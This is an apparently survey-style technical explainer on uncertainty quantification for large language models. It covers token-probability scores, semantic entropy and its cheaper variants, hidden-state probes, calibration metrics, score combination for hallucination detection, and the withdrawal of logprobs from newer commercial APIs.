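# Uncertainty quantification for large language models: uses in safety and reliability

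## How token probabilities become uncertainty scores

Uncertainty quantification assigns a model's output a score for how uncertain the model is about it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text one piece, or token, at a time, and its uncertainty scores are usually computed from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Engineers use the scores to decide whether to show an answer, withhold it, ask the user to clarify, or look something up. Researchers also use them to flag hallucinations (false or unsupported content), detect prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and provide a reward in further training.

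A wide spread in the model's predictions often accompanies error, harm or missing knowledge, and all of these uses assume that it does. But a model can also spread its probability over many phrasings of one correct answer, or put nearly all of it on a wrong answer.

### From a prompt to a distribution

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, drawing on the positions before it. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution.

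A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A temperature setting can sharpen or flatten the distribution before the draw, and a top-p setting cuts off its unlikely tail. The chosen token joins the text and the whole computation runs again, so the probability of an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x is a product:

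p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Older work on uncertainty mostly dealt with classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed list of labels and so produce a single distribution per input. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that those methods do not carry over directly to LLMs, because an LLM produces a new distribution at every step and the set of possible answers has no practical limit. The scores below all reduce this series of distributions to one number, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

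### Scores from a single answer

Token entropy measures how spread out one next-token distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms in the entropy sum are about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.90 nats. Three equally likely tokens would give about 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give about 0.11.

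Cruder measures of the same distribution use only the probabilities of the one or two most likely tokens. One such uncertainty score is one minus the largest probability, which here is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The likelihood margin is the difference between the two largest probabilities, here 0.3. First-token confidence is the largest probability at the first position of the response, before any wording has been chosen.

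A natural score for a whole answer is the sequence log-probability, which is the logarithm of the product above and equals the sum of the token log-probabilities. This score penalises long answers. An answer of four tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of 0.8⁴, or 0.41, while an answer of eight such tokens has a probability of 0.17. The longer answer looks less than half as trustworthy, even though the model was equally confident in every token. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives −0.22 for both answers. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as the exponential of the average negative log-probability, which is 1.25 for both. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of one, and higher values mean that it gave the text a lower probability per token.

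Averaging can hide a single uncertain token. In a ten-token answer, nine tokens might have probability 0.99 and one, perhaps the date the user asked for, might have 0.2. The average log-probability is −0.17, which is better than that of an answer whose tokens all have probability 0.8, because the easy tokens dilute the one that carries the information. The minimum token probability, 0.2, reveals the uncertain token, but it is also low when an answer contains a harmless but unusual word, so neither rule is right for all text.

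A developer can compute perplexity for text the model did not write, such as a prompt or a document. A single pass over the text, without generating anything, gives the probability of each token given those before it, and the score is calculated from these probabilities.

### Scores from several answers

Everything so far concerns one answer, or one position in it. Kang and colleagues separate such scores, which belong to a pair of question and answer, from scores that belong to the question alone. Predictive entropy is the main example of a question-level score. It applies the entropy formula to whole answers:

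H(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x), summed over all possible answers y

Nobody can compute that sum, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. The standard estimate draws N answers from the model and averages their negative log-probabilities. If three draws have probabilities 0.41, 0.41 and 0.17, the estimate is (0.89 + 0.89 + 1.79) / 3, or about 1.19 nats. With one draw, the estimate is the negative log-probability of that single answer. Long answers inflate this estimate too, so researchers often divide each term by the answer's length, though the result is then no longer strictly the entropy of the answers.

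Predictive entropy also rises when a model words the same answer in different ways. If a model answers a price question with "10 cents" half the time and "$0.10" the other half, its predictive entropy is at least 0.69 nats even though both answers give the same price. To remove this effect, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

| Score | What it computes | Answers generated | Token probabilities needed |
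|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Spread of one next-token distribution | One | Yes, ideally for the whole vocabulary |
| First-token confidence | Largest probability at the first position | One token is enough | Yes, at one position |
| Sequence log-probability | Sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens | One | Yes, for the chosen tokens |
| Normalised log-probability, perplexity | The same, averaged per token | One, or none for existing text | Yes, for each token scored |
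| Minimum token probability | Probability of the answer's least likely token | One | Yes, for the chosen tokens |
| Predictive entropy | Average negative log-probability of sampled answers | Several | Yes, for the chosen tokens |
| Agreement between answers | How far sampled answers match or contradict one another | Several | No |

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source Python package from CVS Health, divides uncertainty scores by whether they need token probabilities. "White-box" scores do, and those computed from a single answer add no delay or generation cost. "Black-box" scores work with any model but require repeated generation, which takes time and money. When an interface returns only the few most likely tokens at each position, the package computes entropy over those alone. This approximation works well when the distribution is peaked but badly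 when much of the probability belongs to the missing tokens.

### Lack of knowledge and real variety

Entropy alone does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A model may spread its probability widely both when asked to name a grey cat and when asked what year a minor painter was born. Many names would suit the cat, and more training would not and should not narrow them down. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The question about the painter has one right answer, which the model has not learned. Better data would help, so this uncertainty is epistemic. Kang and colleagues tie hallucination closely to epistemic uncertainty, because a model that has to answer where it lacks knowledge is more likely to invent something.

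There is a classical way to separate them. It treats the model's parameters θ (the numbers that training sets) as themselves uncertain, and asks how much plausible versions of the model would disagree:

H(y | x) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

The left side of the equation is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] is the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I(y; θ | x) is the remainder and represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two versions of a model and two possible answers. If both versions give each answer a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If each version is certain of a different answer, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 for each answer and the total is still 0.69 nats, but all of it is epistemic.

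Applying this requires several plausible versions of the model. For small networks, researchers train an ensemble or randomly switch off parts of one network at each pass. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that an LLM's parameters are too numerous, and often too inaccessible, for a good approximation. Drawing many answers from one model doesn't solve this, because the parameters stay fixed. The mutual information is then zero by construction, and the formula counts all the entropy as aleatoric, including the part that comes from missing knowledge about the painter.

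The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is also less firm than it looks. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who showed that two classes can overlap when a model sees one feature but become separable when it sees a second, so uncertainty that seemed irreducible can be reduced. Kang and colleagues still find the distinction useful, while Liang and colleagues set it aside. In practice, a developer who has only token probabilities is closer to the position of Liang and colleagues, because the probabilities don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty and the developer has to use knowledge of the task to interpret them. Entropy is a fair proxy for ignorance on questions with a single short answer, where valid responses vary little except in phrasing, but a poor one on open-ended requests.

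### How to judge a score

Uncertainty has no true value to compare a score against, so researchers test the score against something they can label, most often whether the answer was correct. Liang and colleagues observe that researchers judge correctness by different rules, such as exact match with a reference or equivalence of meaning, often without stating which, and then compare the results as if they measured the same thing.

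The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

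A rejection curve uses the same ranking. The system refuses the most uncertain answers first, and the curve plots the accuracy of those that remain. In the example, accuracy starts at 60%. Refusing the answer scored 0.9 raises it to 75%. Refusing the next, which is correct, lowers it to 67%, and refusing the one scored 0.4 leaves two answers, both correct. Unlike AUROC, the curve shows how many answers a developer loses for each gain in accuracy.

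A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Scores that are not probabilities, such as entropy in nats, have to be converted into probabilities before their calibration can be measured this way.

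Good ranking does not imply good calibration. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1.0. But its average confidence is 0.974, which gives a calibration error of 0.37 if all the answers share one bin, and a user who trusted its "95% sure" answers would be wrong every time. If the same model instead gave every answer 0.6, its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because the scores would not separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling scores without changing their order can change calibration but not AUROC. Given labelled data, it is therefore a fairly easy way to fix the first model's overconfidence, but it cannot improve a score that ranks badly.

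To act on a score, a system needs a threshold, and a threshold produces false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 450 flags, of which 400 are correct. If only 50 are wrong, it raises 135 flags, of which 40 are correct. AUROC is the same in both cases. Tests on balanced or difficult question sets can therefore overstate how reliable a detector's flags will be in use, when most answers are correct (or most prompts are harmless), and a threshold chosen in one setting may not suit another.

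### Four places to read uncertainty

Token probabilities are only one stage of the model's computation. Liang and colleagues distinguish four stages and sort existing methods by the stage each one measures.

- Component updates are what each part of a layer adds to the hidden state.
- Hidden states are the running sums of those updates.
- Token probabilities come from converting a hidden state into a distribution over the vocabulary.
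- Meanings come from grouping whole answers that amount to the same thing, using some outside judge of sameness.

Each stage determines the one below it in the list, and each conversion discards information. Adding up the updates discards which component contributed what. Converting to probabilities discards the overall length of the hidden-state vector, and grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. Whether a loss does harm depends on the target. If the target depends only on what an answer means, discarding the wording removes noise. But if two hidden states lead to the same token probabilities and differ in the property of interest, no score built from those probabilities can distinguish them. Liang and colleagues illustrate both situations with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On an opinion question, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of one stance,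 so the meaning of its answers was a better guide to its uncertainty. On a mathematics question, its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, although its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

How much does the discarded information matter in practice? Liang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that learn to predict from a model's internal signals whether its answer is correct, on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), PopQA (facts about particular people and things) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

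| Deepest place read | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

The order is roughly what the theory predicts, but the gains are modest, and this model shows the largest of them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores on TriviaQA range from 0.882 to 0.900. On multiple-choice questions the gaps nearly vanish, since a one-letter answer has no wording to discard. Each row adds its features to those of the rows beneath it, and the bottom row already uses 20 sampled answers per question. The table therefore shows how much looking inside the model adds once those samples are available, and gives little indication of how well hidden states would work alone. The added value was greatest for wrong answers that the model had given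 with high confidence.

Ready-made formulas, including average token entropy, scored no higher than the trained probe at the same stage. Unlike entropy, though, a probe needs labelled examples and a training run.

### Who can read token probabilities in late 2026

A developer who runs an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen can read from all four places. A developer who uses a commercial API gets the text and whatever else the provider chooses to return. Providers once commonly returned token probabilities, usually under the name "logprobs", but OpenAI and Google have since withdrawn them from many of their newest models.

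In *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI instructs developers not to request log-probabilities or set temperature or top-p for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probability requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which stops the model from generating intermediate text before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so developers can apparently still get token probabilities from those three models with reasoning switched off. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traced the policy back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

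Google added log-probabilities to Gemini models and then dropped them from newer ones within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt later reported getting no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. According to a reply on Google's forum, this is intended and the 3.X models no longer provide them, but the reply does not settle whether Gemini 4 will. Another developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro until it stopped one day. A change like this could break a safety check that relies on log-probabilities.

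Repeated sampling is still possible everywhere, but with less control than before. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) state that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for temperature and top-p. The evidence for Anthropic's models is thinner. A user's post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects non-default values for the same settings, but does not mention token probabilities. Published results that depend on a particular temperature may therefore be impossible to reproduce on these models.

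Even if providers returned every token probability, reasoning would make uncertainty harder to measure. The probabilities of the final answer's tokens are conditional on the preceding reasoning, which has often already settled the answer. Suppose a model is run ten times on one question. It reasons its way to answer A six times and answer B four times, and states its conclusion with a probability of 0.99 each time. Within each run, there is almost no entropy at the answer. Across runs, the 60 to 40 split has an entropy of about 0.67 nats, which a developer can find only by running the model repeatedly and comparing the answers.

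## Detecting hallucinations from token probabilities and repeated answers

A model that has learned the capital of France will answer Paris every time, while one that hasn't may name a different city on each run. Many hallucination detectors measure this disagreement, and the best known is semantic entropy. It needs several answers to every question, which takes a lot of compute, so much of the later research is on getting the same information from fewer answers, or from the token probabilities of a single answer.

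### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in 2023 in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published an extended version in *Nature* in 2024. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe how it works:

1. Draw several answers to the same question at a temperature above zero. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A natural language inference model, which is a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, compares them in both directions. An answer joins a group if it and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise it starts a new group.
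3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group C_k.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p(C_k) log p(C_k).
5. Flag a likely hallucination if the entropy is above a threshold.

The comparison has to run in both directions because one answer can be more specific than another. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so the two stay in separate groups.

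Suppose ten answers to a question about Australia's capital are "Canberra" five times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice. If every wording counts as a different answer, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the entropy is 1.03 nats. Semantic entropy merges the first two wordings because they mean the same thing. The shares are then 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50 nats, so more than half of the original entropy came from differences in wording.

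This example uses only counts, so the method works with any model that returns text. Another version uses the probability of each distinct answer. If the model gives the three wordings probabilities of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.05, rescaling them to sum to one gives the Canberra group 0.90 and the Sydney group 0.10, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. Kang and colleagues print a third formula, which averages −log p(C_k) over the groups without weighting them by probability. For groups of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives 0.92. All three are called semantic entropy, so a threshold chosen for one implementation may be badly wrong for another.

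The threshold has to come from labelled examples, since there is no natural point at which an answer becomes unreliable. With ten answers and simple counting, a nine-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.33 nats and an eight-to-two split gives 0.50, so a threshold of 0.4 flags any question on which at least two answers differ from the most common one.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that too much randomness in sampling inflates the entropy and too little hides real inconsistency. At a very low temperature, a model will repeat the same answer whether or not it is correct.

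The method can detect confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that change from one run to the next. It misses errors that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then zero. It is also slow. Kossen and colleagues put the computation at five to ten times that of ordinary generation, and comparing the answers adds more. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 calls to the inference model.

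### Getting by with fewer answers

The counting version is crude when there are few answers. If the first three agree, the estimate is zero, although three draws hardly rule out a different fourth. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach instead. They treat the true probability of each meaning as unknown, start from a prior belief that covers every way of dividing the probability, and update it after each answer. The estimate is the average entropy under the updated belief:

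E[h] = ψ(Kα + N + 1) − Σ [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1)

Here N is the number of answers so far, K the number of possible meanings, c_j the number of answers with meaning j, α the strength of the prior, and ψ the digamma function. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the estimate is 0.50 nats after one answer, 0.35 after five answers that all agree, and 0.25 after ten. Counting alone would give zero in all three cases.

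Ciosek and colleagues also use the probabilities of the sampled answers, which they describe as key to good results. A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers that express it. If the only sampled answer has probability 0.9, its meaning has probability at least 0.9, and with two possible meanings the entropy cannot exceed 0.33 nats. The estimator is therefore of some use even after a single answer. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown in advance, so the method learns how common each number is from a small separate set of questions and averages over the possibilities.

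The system keeps sampling answers while the variance of the belief is above a chosen level, so difficult questions get more answers than those with a clear result. On average across datasets, the method matched the AUROC of the original with 41% fewer answers, or about six where Farquhar and colleagues used ten. Because it estimates the same quantity, it still cannot detect errors that the model repeats across answers.

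### Predicting semantic entropy from a hidden state

Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probe needs no repeated sampling once trained. It is a linear classifier that uses one hidden state to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. To train it, they ran a model on questions from standard datasets, saved a hidden state from one answer per question, and drew ten more answers to compute the semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low at the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. Training doesn't require the right answers, so a developer could use unlabelled questions.

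The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well when applied to the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. Some of the highest figures are misleading because one dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions. These leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can score well just by recognising them.

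Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues retested Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA after adding a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether their probes could detect wrong answers, which is harder than predicting entropy, and compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two kinds performed about equally on familiar datasets. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and answer length. One likely reason is that a probe trained on correctness learns which topics a model handles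 well in a particular dataset, which doesn't help on other datasets. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe. The probes need access to hidden states, so they work only on open-weight models.

### Using raw logits

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sampling and grouping but replaces the probabilities with logits, the raw scores that go into the softmax function. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so with two candidate tokens, logits of 10 and 7 give the same probabilities (0.95 and 0.05) as logits of 3 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits is informative because models tend to produce larger logits on material that resembles their training data.

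They define a token's energy as its negative logit, average the energy over each answer, and add up the averages within a group of answers that share a meaning:

U(C_k) = (1/n) Σ_{i in C_k} (1/T_i) Σ_t −z(x_t⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here n is the number of sampled answers, T_i the length of answer i in tokens, and z the logit of the token the model chose. Lower energy means lower uncertainty. Unlike semantic entropy, the score still varies when every answer falls into one group.

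Ma and colleagues tested it with two models on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a Chinese question set:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, only questions where all answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

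Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the questions in the last column because it assigns them all an entropy of zero. Semantic Energy does better, but its AUROC of about 0.6 is a weak basis for trusting or rejecting an individual answer. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the model's predictions nor its training loss, so ordinary training doesn't determine what a given logit level means. Each model therefore has to be checked to see whether its logit level tracks reliability. Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy.

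### Combining average and maximum entropy

The Calibrated Entropy Score, proposed by Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, needs only one answer and no grouping. Because an average can hide one very uncertain token, the score uses both the average token entropy of an answer, h̄, and the maximum, h_max.

To put the two on the same scale, they first collect token entropies from answers known to be free of hallucination. The reference function F̂₀(z) is the share of those entropies that are no higher than z. The score is the geometric mean of the two results:

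CES = √(F̂₀(h̄) × F̂₀(h_max))

Suppose the average entropy of a new answer is higher than 70% of the reference values and its maximum is higher than 98%. The score is √(0.70 × 0.98), or 0.83. If the maximum were higher than only 85%, the score would be 0.77. A version without labels builds the reference from all available answers and assumes that few of them contain hallucinations.

Villani and colleagues prove two guarantees under the assumption that the token entropies of a faithful answer are independent draws from one distribution. One is that, with L calibration answers, the chance that the reference function is wrong by ε or more at any point is at most 2 exp(−2Lε²). For 500 answers and an error of 0.1, that chance is less than one in 10,000.

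The other covers the detector's mistakes. If hallucinated answers have a higher average and a higher maximum entropy than faithful ones, false alarms and missed hallucinations both become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. For false alarms the bound is

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²)

where m is the number of tokens in the answer, d the size of the vocabulary, and μ − μ₀ the margin between the cut-off for average entropy and the average for faithful answers. The bound is very loose at ordinary lengths. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a margin of 0.5 nats and an answer of 100 tokens, it promises only that false alarms will stay below 70%. Getting that down to 5% would take an answer of about 830 tokens. Computing entropy over only the 20 likeliest tokens makes the bound much tighter, at 0.4% for 100 tokens, but it then applies to a truncated entropy that is least accurate when the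 model is most uncertain.

The independence assumption is also doubtful because each token depends on those before it, and Villani and colleagues accept that it does not strictly hold. The guarantee does not help when a model hallucinates with the same entropy pattern as in its faithful answers. The researchers also report that the method loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include many answers to factual questions.

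The researchers tested the score on eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Token entropies from hallucinated and faithful answers differed significantly in 72 combinations. Even after they removed the difference in averages, the shape of the distributions differed in all 80. But the differences were small, and tests that pool thousands of tokens will detect even small ones.

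The gain over older scores is small too. For Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the unlabelled version's AUROC ranged from 0.013 below to 0.021 above that of plain perplexity across the eight benchmarks, with an average gain of about 0.005. The score beat semantic entropy in 72% of direct comparisons and used only one answer where semantic entropy needs several, but a statistical test over all the methods found no significant difference between the two. Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers to build the reference function and to evaluate the score, so the results do not show how well a calibration works on new questions.

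### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

TokenSAR deals with diluted averages in another way. Duan and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, give each token a weight according to how much it contributes to the meaning of the answer. In the notation of Kang and colleagues, the weighted probability of an answer is

P̄(y | x) = Π p(y_l | y_<l, x)^(w_l)

and its negative logarithm is the uncertainty score, −Σ w_l log p(y_l | y_<l, x). Ma and colleagues write the same idea in terms of token entropies:

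H_w = Σ w_t H_t, where the weights w_t sum to one

One way to weight a token is to delete it and measure how much the answer's meaning changes. This gives almost no weight to "the" and much more to a date that contains the whole answer.

The ten-token answer from the previous section had an average negative log-probability of only 0.17, although the date had a probability of just 0.2. If the date gets a weight of 0.6 and the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.4, the score rises to 0.97. However, if the weighting model gives an unimportant word a high weight, the score will exaggerate harmless uncertainty about phrasing.

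A related method, MARS, gives weight to the tokens that directly answer the question. SAR combines TokenSAR with several sampled answers and gives more weight to answers that resemble the others.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Answers per question | Additional work | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five to ten | Entailment checks between answers | Text alone, if it uses counts |
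| Bayesian estimate | About 41% fewer | The same checks, plus a small set of questions to learn from | Text and answer probabilities |
| Semantic entropy probe | One, or none | Training on questions with ten answers each | Hidden states |
| Semantic Energy | Several | Entailment checks between answers | Logits |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | One | A set of calibration answers | Next-token distribution at every position |
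| TokenSAR | One | A relevance weight for every token | Probabilities of the chosen tokens |

Most of the newest commercial models no longer return token probabilities, so the counting version of semantic entropy is the only method in this table that developers can still use on them. It also costs more on these models, because a reasoning model has to reason separately for every sampled answer.

Published accuracy figures vary so much between studies that comparing them across papers is risky. Comparisons within a single study are safer. Kang and colleagues and Villani and colleagues both tested semantic entropy with GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, but Kang's team reported an AUROC of 0.81, while Villani's reported 0.56, barely better than guessing. The model and question set were the same, so the gap must come from the experimental set-up, such as the prompts, the sampling or the way each team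 decided which answers were wrong.

In one of the broadest comparisons, *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). Among the 16 methods they tried on answers without written reasoning, two scores called Deg and EigV ranked best overall. Both measure how similar each pair of answers is, instead of sorting answers into strict groups as semantic entropy does.

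When answers either match completely or not at all, Deg is the chance that two randomly drawn answers disagree, and EigV is the number of distinct meanings. For the eight Canberra answers and two Sydney answers, Deg is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.32, and EigV is 2. When answers are partly similar, both scores take values in between, so a near-match can count as partial agreement.

Results differ widely between models and tasks, which the overall ranks don't show. Each cell gives AUROC values for two of the small models, Qwen3-4B first and Llama-3.2-1B second. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true.

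| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 / 0.62 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Deg | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.36 |

On short factual answers, the best detection method depends on the model. Comparing several answers helped a great deal with the Llama model, but for Qwen3-4B the probability of a single answer worked better and took a fraction of the computation. A developer who chose Deg for its overall rank would generate extra answers and get a worse detector for Qwen3-4B.

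On code, semantic entropy did no better than chance with either model. This may be partly because its inference model was trained on ordinary sentences and has no good way to tell whether two programs do the same thing. Asking the model to assess its own code worked better for Qwen3-4B, but Llama-3.2-1B was more likely to endorse wrong code than right code. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the margins of error are about four or five points, so small differences in that column mean little.

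The mathematics results need similar care, since the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and got very few problems right. The P(True) figure for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K is especially hard to compare with the rest, because the rejection results for P(True) imply a much higher share of correct answers than those for the other methods.

Kang and colleagues compared 16 methods on short answers, mathematics and long biographies. In this selection from their AUROC values, Llama-3-8B comes first and GPT-4o-mini second:

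| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS (trained on labelled answers) | 0.861 / 0.852 | 0.834 / 0.840 | 0.677 / 0.640 |
| SAR | 0.804 / 0.835 | 0.768 / 0.764 | 0.674 / 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.699 / 0.735 | 0.682 / 0.681 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 / 0.836 | 0.579 / 0.652 | 0.698 / 0.717 |

LARS is a small model that takes the question, the answer and the token probabilities as input and learns from labelled examples which combinations signal an error. Its lead on short answers and mathematics suggests that token probabilities contain more information than fixed formulas extract. SAR, which uses no labels, did better than semantic entropy on both tasks. The gap was wider on mathematics, where correctness depends on a few numbers.

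On biographies, LARS loses its advantage, and the best results come from asking the model to state its confidence as a number, which was among the weakest methods on mathematics. No method does well, though, and most scores lie between 0.64 and 0.70. A biography contains many claims, some true and some false, so a single score for the whole text has no correct value. Researchers therefore split the text into separate claims and score each one. For semantic entropy, Pesaranghader and Li recommend prompting the model about one fact at a time and sampling several replies. This shows which claims are doubtful, but checking 20 claims with ten samples each takes 200 further generations. According to Kang and colleagues, the methods still perform worse on individual claims than on short answers.

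### Combining scores

Since no score is best everywhere, a developer may prefer to use several. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combine scores while controlling false alarms. They first collect calibration prompts that the model reliably answers correctly. For a new prompt, they calculate how unusual each score would be among the calibration prompts. If 4 of 99 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one, the result is (1 + 4) / (1 + 99), or 0.05. This number is called a conformal p-value, and a low one means the new prompt does not look like one the model can answer.

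Li and colleagues sort a prompt's p-values from lowest to highest and compare each with its own limit. With four scores and a target of at most 10% false alarms, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, leaving aside a small safety margin. The system flags the prompt if the lowest p-value is within the first limit, or the second lowest is within the second, and so on. This means one extreme score can trigger a flag, as can several moderately unusual ones. The limits are stricter than 0.10 because every extra score is another chance of a false alarm, and flagging a prompt whenever any p-value fell below 0.10 would produce too many.

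With a large enough calibration set, the false-alarm rate stays below the target with high probability, whichever scores the system uses. This guarantee applies only to prompts similar to those in the calibration set, and it does not cover how many hallucinations the system will catch. It also depends on how the researchers defined a correct answer. They sampled 20 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as answered correctly if at least 18 overlapped sufficiently in wording with a reference answer. This rule can accept a false answer phrased much like the true one.

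In tests with Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-V2.5 on two question sets, the combination of scores performed consistently well, while individual scores did well with some models and poorly with others. The scores can share sampled answers, so a system that already samples for semantic entropy can add the others with little extra computation.

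## Wrong answers that uncertainty scores miss

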